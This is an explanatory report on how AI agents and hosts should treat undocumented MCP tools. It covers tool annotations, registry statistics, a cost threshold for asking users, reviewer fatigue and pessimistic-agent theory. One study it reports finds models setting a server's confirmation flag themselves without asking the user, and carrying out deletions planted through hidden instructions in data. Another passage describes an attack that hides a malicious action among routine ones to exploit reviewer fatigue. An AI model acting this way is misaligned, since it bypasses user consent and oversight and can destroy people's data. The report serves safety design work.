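# Should an AI agent assume that an undocumented tool is dangerous?

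## What an agent can know about a tool before using it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools, which are pieces of software that search the web, edit a file, query a database, send an email or pay an invoice. Some tools only fetch information, while others make changes that nobody can reverse, and the people who write tools do not always say which kind a tool is. Developers disagree about what an agent, or the software around it, should assume when a tool's effect is unknown. A cautious default treats the tool as possibly destructive and has a person confirm each call. A trusting default lets the agent call the tool without confirmation unless something marks it as dangerous.

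In this report, a destructive call is one whose effect nobody can undo, such as deleting data, sending a message or making a payment. An undocumented tool is one whose effects the agent cannot learn from its name, description, parameters or labels. A tool can have a description and still be undocumented, because the description may not cover its effects.

### How a tool call works

Most of the evidence on this question comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools that other people run. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant or a chat program. It runs the model and passes the model's calls to the server. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) counted 24,135 servers in the official registry on 22 August 2026, up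 from 16,548 less than six weeks earlier.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. The host sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of every tool it offers. One of them is `reset_workspace`, with the description "Resets the workspace." Its parameter schema, which defines the inputs it accepts, lists only a string called `id`. The host gives the model these definitions along with the user's request, and the model proposes a call, such as `reset_workspace(id="atlas-7")`. The model has only produced text at this point, and the tool has not run. The host then either forwards the call to the server as a `tools/call` request or asks the user first. If the host forwards it, the server runs the tool's code and returns a result, which the host passes to the model.

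The code itself never reaches the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, put this formally. They write a tool as a tuple

t = ⟨name, desc, schema, impl⟩

where impl is the implementation, the code that determines what a call does. The model chooses on the basis of M = ⟨name, desc, schema⟩ alone, picking the tool with the highest probability P(t | q, M) given the user's query q. It follows that two tools with the same name, description and schema are the same tool as far as the model's choice goes, even if one empties a cache and the other empties a disk. A cleverer model does not escape this. It can only make better guesses from the surroundings.

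And `reset_workspace` leaves a lot of room for guessing. Each of these would be an ordinary thing for a programmer to build under that name:

- It clears a build cache, which costs a few minutes of recomputing.
- It closes open files and restores the default window layout.
- It returns every file to the last saved version and discards whatever the user has not yet committed.
- It destroys the virtual machine behind the workspace and creates a fresh one, and a local database goes with the old machine.
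- It deletes the files in the workspace, including files that colleagues share.

The parameter adds to the uncertainty, if anything. An `id` implies that there are several workspaces, but nothing in the definition shows whether "atlas-7" belongs to this user or to a whole team. Neighbouring tools might help a little. Resetting is probably milder than deleting if the same server also offers `delete_workspace`, and it probably does more than clear a cache if the server offers `clear_cache`. The agent cannot safely test the tool to find out, because a test call would be a real reset. Some tools accept a `dry_run` parameter that previews the effect, but this one does not.

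### Four optional labels

Since its revision of 26 March 2025, MCP has partly remedied this by letting a server attach annotations to a tool, including four true-or-false hints about the tool's behaviour. The definitions below come from Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a reference page for the official Python library, and the suggested uses come from a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

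| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if omitted | What a host might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates; if false, it only adds things | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
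| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as web search does; if false, its domain is closed, like that of a memory tool | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a read-only tool changes nothing. `reset_workspace` has no annotations, so its `readOnlyHint` defaults to false and the host must assume it may make changes. Under MCP's other defaults, `destructiveHint` is true, `idempotentHint` is false, and `openWorldHint` is true. The host must therefore also assume that the tool may destroy things, do further damage if called again, and reach systems beyond the user's machine. These assumptions apply because the tool's author left out the annotations, not because anyone judged the tool dangerous.

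The pessimistic defaults are deliberate. The maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that the specification "assumes the worst until told otherwise", and that they kept annotations optional so as not to burden server authors. They advise server authors to mark read-only tools as read-only, additive tools as non-destructive and closed-domain tools as closed. Each of these labels replaces a pessimistic default. The annotations therefore work mainly as a way to mark a tool as less risky than the host would otherwise assume, and how much reason the host has to believe them depends on who runs the server.

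When a tool omits a hint, the host's developer has to apply the specification's pessimistic default. In the Python library, an omitted hint arrives as an empty value, neither true nor false, and the C# library also allows the field to be empty, according to Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*. A host that only checks whether `destructiveHint` is true will therefore treat an unlabelled tool as harmless, which is the opposite of the specification's default.

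The "destructive" label can also be misleading, because MCP contrasts destructive updates with additive ones. Sending an email or making a payment arguably adds a record and removes nothing, so a developer could mark such a tool non-destructive in good faith, even though a sent email can't be taken back. The hints also don't indicate whether an effect can be remedied. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) compares them with what a program would need to know to recover from a bad call, namely whether the call took effect, whether another call can undo it, and whether a preview exists. It finds that none of this can be fully expressed in the four hints. Even if `reset_workspace` had a complete set of labels, an agent couldn't tell from them whether the workspace has a backup.

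The current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, leaves the hints and their fallback values unchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists many changes since November 2025 but none to the annotations, although five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March. The revision did change how a server can ask the user a question partway through a call, which affects where a default can be placed.

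### Three places for a default

The default assumption about an undocumented tool can be set in the model, the host or the server, and different people control each.

How a model responds to an unfamiliar tool by default comes from its training. Given a tool named `reset_workspace`, a model may call it at once, look for documentation first, or ask the user what it does. The Model Context Protocol doesn't specify which of these the model should do. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the protocol's specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may discover and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation.

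The host's default is a rule in ordinary software about when to show an approval prompt, which holds a call until a person allows or refuses it. The rule applies whatever the model believes about the tool. The same chapter says a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call. In a technical standard, that word marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and hosts have used that freedom in very different ways.

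The server's default is what the tool's own code does before it acts. A careful author can have `reset_workspace` ask for confirmation and refuse to proceed without it. MCP calls such a request elicitation. Under the July revision, the server responds to the call with an `input_required` result containing its question. The host shows the question to the user, then resends the call with the answer. This works only if the host supports elicitation. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, point out that the specification does not settle whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host cannot ask.

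Yao and colleagues measured what servers do in practice. They drew 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, had two language models classify a sample of tools by reading the code, and checked 60 of the results against human judgement, which agreed on the type of confirmation in 58 cases. Their estimates for destructive tools, a category in which they include sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands, are as follows:

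| What stands between the call and the effect | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| No confirmation and no destructive label | 70% |
| A destructive label, but no confirmation | 20% |
| A confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| A question to the user, but the tool runs anyway if the host cannot relay it | 0.2% |
| Refusal unless a human has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no check of their own (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the top two rows is much less certain. The interval for the 70% runs from 43% to 88%, because the automatic search missed most destructive tools and the correction for this relies on a close reading of only 40 repositories.

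The tools in the 8.9% typically take a parameter such as `confirm` and refuse to act until it is true. The model sets this parameter itself, so whether it works as a safeguard depends on the model's behavior, whatever the server's author intended. When Yao and colleagues asked an agent to delete a note through such a tool, one model set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it and without consulting the user. The user had requested that deletion, but in other runs the researchers hid an instruction in the data to delete a note the user had never mentioned. When the models attempted this and the hidden text did not mention the flag, they set it anyway and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts.

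The three places also don't coordinate. A server can't tell whether the host has already asked the user, so a strict server can refuse a call that the user has just approved. The opposite failure, in which a call runs without anyone asking the user, is easier to overlook. A server for the mapping program QGIS has its confirmation switched off by default because its developers reasoned that hosts ask the user, but only some hosts do.

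### How often the labels are missing

Afsar randomly sampled 400 of the registry's servers that users install on their own machines through npm, which distributes JavaScript software. He started each one once, without making repairs or supplying passwords, and only 195 ran. These offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Seventy-two servers annotated all their tools, 122 annotated none, and no server annotated only some. A missing annotation is therefore evidence about the server's author, but hardly any evidence about the particular tool. Someone who never uses annotations will leave them off both a harmless `list_files` and a `reset_workspace` that wipes a disk.

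Trofimov and Novikov studied the other half of the registry, the servers that publishers host online. They queried all 9,234 of them in July 2026, received tool lists from 4,838, and recorded the hints on 98,291 tools. The share of tools with no hints was 26.0%, far lower than Afsar's figure, largely because a single publisher accounts for 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and fills in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share is 47.2%, fairly close to Afsar's figure.

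The same census shows that a filled-in field may convey little. `destructiveHint` was present on 65.8% of tools, but 52.8% of all tools paired it with a `readOnlyHint` of true, which makes it meaningless. That leaves 12.9% of tools on which the hint has meaning, including only 3.1% on which it declares the tool destructive. These last two figures change little when the large publisher is excluded (11.7% and 3.2%), so they aren't due to a single contributor.

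In a third, bleaker count, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools in 100 popular servers from GitHub (*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*).

| Count | Servers sampled | Tools | Without annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | Hosted online, all that responded | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, minus the largest publisher | | 54,064 | 47.2% |
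| Afsar | Installed locally, random draw | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | Popular on GitHub | 1,856 | 82.5% |

Besides differing by chance, the samples were drawn from different kinds of servers. Afsar sampled local servers that start without a password, from an npm group that makes up under a third of the registry. Trofimov and Novikov covered only online servers. Popularity doesn't obviously explain Shi's high figure, because Afsar found a lower unlabelled share, 41.5%, in a hand-picked set of well-known servers. Timing may play a part, since Shi and colleagues searched for vulnerability reports in February 2026, half a year before Afsar drew his sample. A reasonable guess is that an arbitrary tool an agent meets today has about a one in two chance of having no label.

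A tool without a description can still have a name that shows what it does, such as `delete_file`. Nearly every tool also has some description (2,759 of Afsar's 2,766), so the main issue is what the descriptions leave out. Shi and colleagues found that 65% give only the tool's basic function, and 7% mention any security restriction. Wang and colleagues used a language model to compare descriptions with code across 10,831 servers, and recorded 773 cases of missing side effects and 931 of behaviour that the description did not declare. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher failure rate, with 56% of 856 descriptions failing to state the tool's purpose clearly. But the standard was strict. Three models graded each description from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. `airbnb_search` failed with grades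 of 3, 2 and 3, although few people would expect a tool with that name to delete files.

None of these studies counts strictly undocumented tools, such as `reset_workspace`, whose effect is still unclear after an agent has read everything available about them. They do give some idea of how often destructive tools go undeclared. Yao and colleagues had every tool in 40 repositories classified from its code, and 319 of 1,519 (about a fifth) could do something destructive. In the census of online servers, developers declared 3.1% of their tools destructive. The two groups of servers differ, and Yao's definition is broader, so the gap doesn't measure concealment. Still, it is large enough that an agent looking only for a destructive label would probably miss most of the tools that deserve one.

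## When asking first is worth its cost

Labels are often missing, so a host has to decide whether to allow many calls without knowing what they do. If most calls are harmless, asking a person about every one wastes time, but a host that never asks may let through a call that wipes a shared disk. A short calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. It doesn't favour either default, since people on each side can use their own estimates.

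### The threshold

Let p be the chance that a call does irreversible harm the user did not want, and let L be the loss in dollars if it does. An agent that simply makes the call has an expected loss of pL. If the host asks a person first, the question costs k, which covers the person's time and the interruption. The person stops a dangerous call with probability c, the catch rate, so harm still gets through with probability p(1 − c). Asking is the better choice when

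k + p(1 − c)L < pL

which simplifies to pcL > k. The threshold is therefore

p* = k / (cL)

A host should ask when p is above p* and make the call when p is below it.

Two of these quantities are easy to misread. The chance p covers only destructive calls that are mistakes, because people often want things deleted, sent or paid. Yao and colleagues found that roughly a fifth of tools are destructive. If one call in a thousand to such a tool is a mistake (an invented rate), p for an arbitrary tool is about 1 in 5,000. The catch rate depends on what the person knows as well as on how carefully they read. A user who sees a prompt about `reset_workspace(id="atlas-7")` may know no more than the model about what the tool does.

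This example uses invented numbers to set the threshold for asking before calling `reset_workspace`. A question costs $0.50, which is half a minute of someone's time at $60 an hour. The loss is $10,000 if the tool deletes files that colleagues share, and $50 if it discards a little unsaved work. One reviewer catches every dangerous call, while the other catches 13.6%, which is poor but perhaps not unrealistic.

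| Loss if the call goes wrong | Threshold with a perfect reviewer (c = 1) | Threshold with a poor reviewer (c = 0.136) |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 2,700 |
| $50 | 1% | about 7% |

Replacing the perfect reviewer with the poor one raises the threshold about sevenfold. This changes the decision only if p lies between the two thresholds. With a possible loss of $10,000 and p at 1 in 5,000, asking is worthwhile with the perfect reviewer but not the poor one. At 1 in 500, asking either reviewer is worthwhile, because stopping even one disaster in seven saves an average of about $3 per question, and each question costs fifty cents. If the possible loss is only $50, neither probability justifies asking.

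The condition can also be written as pL > k/c. This form is useful when a tool might do several different things, because their expected losses can be added. Suppose `reset_workspace` has a 1 in 50 chance of discarding $50 of unsaved work and a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting $10,000 of shared files. The expected losses are $1 and $10, so nearly all of the $11 total comes from the rarer outcome. That total exceeds k/c for both reviewers ($0.50 and about $3.70).

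Horvitz applied the same reasoning in 1999, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help and acted if it exceeded a threshold computed from the utilities of four outcomes (acting or not, when the user did or did not want help). Users could also set the thresholds by hand, but Horvitz pointed out that doing so still implies values for the outcomes. Similarly, a developer whose host never prompts for unlabelled tools has in effect assumed that the expected harm of such a call is below k/c, whether or not anyone worked it out.

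### Wrongful refusals

People also refuse calls that would have been fine. Let B be the benefit of a harmless call and f the chance that the person wrongly refuses it. Asking then costs an additional (1 − p)fB on average, and the threshold becomes

p* = (k + fB) / (cL + fB)

If the reset is worth $20 to the user and people wrongly refuse 5% of the time, fB is $1, twice the cost of the question. Including it raises the threshold for a $10,000 loss and a perfect catch rate from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6,700.

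Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reach a related result from a different starting point. Their agent tries to preserve people's ability to attain whatever goals they might have, and it sometimes asks a person to confirm a command in case it was a slip. As people make more slips, the agent at first asks more often, but beyond some point it asks less, because someone who often errs will also often fail to confirm a command they meant. In their worked example, with a 10% error rate and a person who is only slightly impatient, the best number of confirmations is one.

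Once B is in the calculation, there is a third option, which is not to call the tool at all. Refusing outright gives up B but risks nothing. Asking beats refusing only when

(1 − p)(1 − f)B > k + p(1 − c)L

That gives a second threshold, above which the agent should leave the tool alone. With the same invented numbers, the two thresholds are as follows:

| Loss | Catch rate | Call without asking if p is below | Refuse without asking if p is above |
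|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 | 1 in 6,700 | 97% |
| $10,000 | 0.136 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 470 |
| $50 | 1 | 2.9% | 97% |
| $50 | 0.136 | 19% | 30% |

If the reviewer catches every harmful call, the agent should ask about almost every risky one. With the poor reviewer and a large loss, asking is the best choice only when the chance of harm is between about 1 in 910 and 1 in 470. The agent should make safer calls without asking and should not make riskier ones.

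Doctors face the same kind of choice when they decide whether to withhold a treatment, test first or treat straight away. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease and shows that a test is worth doing between them. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of both the test and the treatment. Horvitz also found two thresholds when he let LookOut ask the user a question. For current agents, *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes routing between executing, asking and refusing.

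*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule for language models. The agent estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the value of its best action now. It asks only if the difference exceeds the cost of the question. The threshold above is the special case with two states of the world and a yes-or-no answer. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers supplied the payoffs, counting a correct diagnosis ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, and the questions had answers. With an undocumented tool, the agent has to guess L, and the user may not know the answer.

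### Learning from earlier calls

Agents often call the same tool many times, and if a person's answer settles what the tool does, it applies to the later calls too. Over m calls the chance of harm is roughly mp when p is small, so a single question that covers all of them is worth asking when p is above k/(mcL). If the agent is going to reset workspaces twenty times, the first threshold in the example falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 400,000. This is a good reason to ask before the first use and remember the answer, although a mistaken approval would also carry over to later calls.

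The agent can also learn without asking anyone, by watching what happens. Let h be the initial probability that the tool is of a harmful kind, and a the chance that a harmful tool does damage on any one call. After n calls with no damage, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next call does harm:

p(n) = h·a·(1 − a)ⁿ / (1 − h + h(1 − a)ⁿ)

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use an equation of the same form for a different purpose, namely to track how likely a search is to succeed after several failures. Take h = 20% and a = 10%, both invented:

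| Harmless calls so far | Chance that the next call does harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.013% (about 1 in 7,800) |

If the loss is $10,000 and reviewers never wrongly refuse a call, asking a perfect reviewer stops being worthwhile after 59 harmless calls, and asking the poor one after 41. If the loss is $50, asking the perfect reviewer stops being worthwhile after 8 harmless calls, and asking the poor one is never worthwhile.

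The update relies on every call being a fair sample of what the tool does, which is false for many tools. Suppose an agent has reset `atlas-7` and other scratch workspaces 59 times without trouble, and then calls `reset_workspace(id="shared-main")`. If the tool deletes files, it did so in the earlier calls too, and nobody minded because the scratch workspaces held nothing of value. Those 59 calls are therefore almost no evidence that resetting the shared workspace is safe. A tool that takes a shell command or a database query as its argument is an extreme case, since each call can have a different effect. The update also goes wrong if damage is discovered late, as when someone looks for a deleted file a month afterwards, or if the server's operator has changed the code since the earlier calls.

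### How one question affects the next

The other complication works against asking, because a person who has approved forty harmless calls may not read the forty-first. If each question lowers the chance of catching a harmful call at every later question by δ, its full cost is k plus δ times the total expected harm of those later calls. Suppose δ is 0.02 and thirty more questions will follow, each about a call with an expected harm of $2. The lost attention then costs 0.02 × $60 = $1.20, more than the $0.50 for the person's time. For a $10,000 loss and an otherwise perfect reviewer, the threshold for asking rises from a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm to about 1 in 5,900.

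Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a reviewer becomes less reliable as the number of actions to review grows. He labelled 125 actions of a coding agent by hand as safe (42), needing approval (52) or to be blocked (31), many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judged the first C actions perfectly. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the cut-off and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because they scored too low to be reviewed or because the reviewer was no longer reliable and approved them.

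| Questions before fatigue begins (C) | Best share of actions to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if every action is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With fatigue included, referring everything was worse than referring about two-thirds, whatever the capacity. Without fatigue, referring almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, where Turan set the penalty at 1 for a needless question and 50 for letting a blocked action through. The formula gives the same answer, since a ratio of 50 to 1 puts the threshold at 2%.

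Turan assumed the fatigue curve, however, rather than measuring it, and he says that the result follows from it. If reliability falls steadily enough with each question, another question about a probably safe action must eventually do more harm than good. The simulation can't show whether real reviewers tire after 10 questions or 500, and in his model they never recover, not even overnight. The best share of actions to refer, 64–72%, doesn't transfer to ordinary use either. Two-thirds of his actions (83 of 125) were dangerous by his own labels, so the best policy referred about as many actions as there were dangerous ones. Dangerous calls are presumably far rarer in ordinary use, and the best share would probably be much lower.

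Some evidence suggests that real reviewers become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing AI agents' code gradually approved more of it and commented 28% less, although part of this may be reasonable trust in agents that had done well. Turan also simulated how an attacker could exploit declining attention by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of routine ones. When the host referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to get the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When the host referred 26%, the attack failed until the stream reached about 100 actions.

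Experiments with people also favour a moderate number of checks, at least when mistakes can be fixed. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) presents a model that places checks within a long task to minimise the expected total time, including time spent finding and redoing errors. In the study, 48 people supervised agents both with these intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The model includes no loss other than time, so it understates the value of a check just before an irreversible action.

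The burden of asking a question also depends on what other questions and work are waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang studied several agents that share one person, and proved that no rule that ranks questions by considering each agent separately is always optimal. They also showed that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it loses less time waiting for the answer. So k is smaller for an agent that asks about `reset_workspace` at the start of a job and writes code while it waits than for one that stops working until it gets an answer.

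### Why not just assume the worst?

The analysis above weights each loss by its probability. Some people will object that nobody knows these probabilities for an undocumented tool, so it is sensible to plan for the worst. Under maximin, the best-known rule of this kind, the agent chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Maximin ranks refusing first and asking last for every tool that could conceivably do serious damage, however unlikely that damage is. If the agent refuses, the worst outcome is that the job doesn't get done. If it makes the call, the worst outcome is a loss of L. If it asks, the person may approve a harmful call, which loses L plus the cost of the question. An agent that followed maximin would hardly do anything. MCP's pessimistic defaults are milder. A host that treats an unlabelled tool as destructive and then asks the user sets p high and depends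 on c to make the question worthwhile.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that every rule for deciding without probabilities is terrible, and that this is a reason to think any minimally rational agent can always assign some. An agent's ignorance about tools is only partial anyway, since there are counts of how many are destructive, and a host can log how often calls go wrong. Still, nobody can give p precisely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four main challenges to expected utility theory. But a rough range is often enough. If p is somewhere between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500, a $50 loss never justifies a question at the prices above, because the whole range is under the 1% threshold. With a $10,000 loss, the threshold falls within the range, so the imprecision matters.

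Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, draws on environmental law to make a more moderate case for worst-case thinking. He separates two principles that are often both called precaution. Where catastrophe is possible, he thinks special precautions against the worst case make sense. Where a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, he would have them pay for an option to prevent it later. Most tool calls can't cause a catastrophe in his sense, though one that wipes a hospital's records might. The second principle applies to tools much more widely, and it rests on an economic argument that doesn't need worst-case reasoning.

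### The value of waiting

An agent that holds back a call can still make it later, but it can't take back a destructive call. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open quasi-option value, an idea that goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with the example of a government that could either preserve a forest or clear it for farming, without yet knowing what the forest is worth. If the government waits, clearing the forest yields 140, while preserving it yields 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it proves ordinary. Waiting lets the government choose the better option in either case, which it couldn't do if it had committed itself at the start.

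Suppose the agent could find and read the source code behind `reset_workspace` for $2 of time and computing, and that the code would show for certain whether the reset is harmless. The reset is worth $20 if harmless, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it destroys $10,000 of files. Calling now has an expected value of 0.99 × $20 − $100, or about −$80. Never calling is worth $0. Reading first and then calling only if the tool is harmless is worth 0.99 × $20 − $2, or $17.80. If the chance of harm were 1 in 10,000, reading first would be worth about $1 less than calling at once. The break-even point is 1 in 5,000, which is the threshold formula with $2 in place of k and a catch rate of 1.

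According to the OECD chapter, waiting has this kind of value when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn something. Approval prompts often don't provide that chance. If the person who receives the prompt knows no more than the agent and looks nothing up, nobody learns anything from the delay. A prompt that shows which files would be deleted, or links to the code, can give that person new information.

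Adding a premium for irreversibility on top of the calculation would also be a mistake. According to the OECD chapter, quasi-option value comes from comparing all the options properly, including the option to wait, and is not a further component of what the forest is worth. For an agent, L already includes irreversibility, since it would otherwise be only the cost of undoing the call, and c already includes the benefit of learning. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter describes, option value existed but mattered less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Something similar may well hold for tools. If a host's estimate of L is wrong by a factor of a hundred, careful reasoning about delay won't correct for that error.

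Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The chapter's example is global warming, where delaying action avoids spending money that can't be recovered but lets the damage build up. An agent that waits until morning for permission to revoke a stolen password, or to cancel an order before it ships, may be too late to prevent the harm. For calls like these, k should include the harm from waiting, which can far outweigh half a minute of someone's time.

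### The numbers in dispute

People who accept this arithmetic can still choose opposite defaults. They disagree largely about L, particularly whether backups, spending limits and isolated test environments can make it small before the agent calls anything. If they can, the threshold rises and most questions aren't worth asking. They also disagree about c, the share of dangerous calls that people actually stop, and how fast it falls as the number of prompts grows. The case for the cautious default depends on c staying well above zero at the number of prompts that default would produce, which may be very large. The burden of each question and the rate of wrongful refusals matter most to whoever has to answer the prompts, and hardly at all to someone who looks only at the disasters.

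The dispute over p is partly about how large it is and partly about whether it belongs to the tool or to each call. Both defaults assign one p to an undocumented tool and act on it. If the risk depends mainly on the arguments, and resetting a scratch workspace is far less risky than resetting a shared one, no single p for `reset_workspace` will put both calls on the right side of the threshold.

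## The case for assuming the worst

People can favour the cautious default without thinking that most tools are dangerous. Its supporters expect hosts to misjudge tools often, and they argue that mistakes on the side of caution do less harm and are easier to notice and correct.

### An old rule of computer security

The idea is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing systems that many people share in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and list the conditions for granting it, rather than allow everything and list the exceptions.

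Their argument rests on how each design fails. Whoever writes the rules for a large system will overlook something. If the rules list what people may do, an oversight blocks a legitimate user, who soon complains. If they list what people may not do, an oversight gives someone access they shouldn't have, and in normal use nobody notices.

The same holds for `reset_workspace`. If a host asks about it needlessly, the user sees the prompt, finds out that the reset only clears a cache, and can tell the host to stop asking. If the host instead keeps a list of dangerous tools and `reset_workspace` is missing from it, the user learns of the omission only after the tool has deleted their files. The threshold calculation doesn't capture this difference because it takes the estimates of p and L as given, while Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with which wrong estimates people get a chance to correct.

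Without that point, the comparison between a wasted question and a permanent loss is weaker than it sounds. At the prices used earlier, one $10,000 loss costs as much as 20,000 questions, or 167 hours of someone's time. An agent that makes 200 calls a day to unlabelled tools, and asks about each one, would reach that total in 100 days.

Saltzer and Schroeder's default is also stricter than the cautious default, since it refuses access without asking anyone. An approval prompt is closer to what their glossary calls a prescript, a rule that a person must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. But another of their eight principles is that protection should be easy enough for people to apply correctly as a matter of routine, and a host that asks 200 questions a day probably doesn't meet that standard. A user can stop the questions by choosing "always allow",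 but Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the reasons for it may have changed. They offered all eight principles as warnings, and wrote that a design that violates one needs careful review.

### Why MCP starts from the worst case

MCP also treats a missing hint as the riskier answer, partly because a server's author writes the labels and the host may have no reason to trust that author. The MCP blog recounts the debate over the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it.

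A pessimistic default makes that compromise workable. If a label is missing or the host doesn't trust it, the host assumes the tool is dangerous and asks the user. Under an optimistic default, an author could get a destructive tool to run without the host asking the user just by leaving off the labels.

Supporters also expect a strict default to improve the labels over time. If a harmless tool keeps triggering prompts, its author has a reason to mark it read-only, whereas under a trusting default the author gains nothing by doing so. Whether authors respond this way depends on what hosts do with the labels (see the survey of hosts below).

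### A mathematical version

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out what assuming the worst would mean for an idealised agent that learns from rewards. The agent considers many world-models, each of which is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions. It gives each a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule as it observes more. When it has to act, it ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps them, starting from the top, until their probabilities add up to more than a chosen fraction β. It then follows the policy

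π^β = argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν)

where ν ranges over the models it has kept, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π if model ν is true. In other words, it judges each policy by the worst of the kept models and picks the policy that does best on that measure.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the agent has three hypotheses about `reset_workspace`:

| What the reset does | Probability | Running total |
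|---|---|---|
| Clears a cache | 90% | 90% |
| Discards unsaved work | 8% | 98% |
| Deletes shared files | 2% | 100% |

With β at 0.95, the agent keeps the top two hypotheses and ignores the possibility of deletion, however valuable the files are. With β at 0.99, it keeps all three and judges a reset as though it would certainly delete the files. This differs from the threshold rule, under which a 2% chance counts for more when the loss is larger. It also differs from plain maximin, under which even a one-in-a-billion hypothesis could determine the choice.

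Such an agent would rarely try anything new by itself, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, who could be a person. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor decide. It also defers to the mentor whenever its worst-case value is zero, meaning that every policy available to it earns no reward under at least one of the kept models.

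Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w(E)

w(E) is the initial probability of a particular "trap" model, which matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent therefore can't rule this model out before E happens. If β is high enough, the trap model stays among the kept models and the agent avoids E. When w(E) is 1 in 1,000, a β of 0.99999 makes the probability of this at least 99%, while a β of 0.999 guarantees nothing.

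This approach is attractive because nobody has to describe E in advance. The protection applies even if the programmer never imagined that `reset_workspace` might delete a colleague's files, as long as the agent's hypotheses include that kind of trap.

However, nobody can run this agent except with a very simple set of models. The performance result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't estimate how many times the agent will defer before it can manage alone. Cohen and Hutter also mention earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

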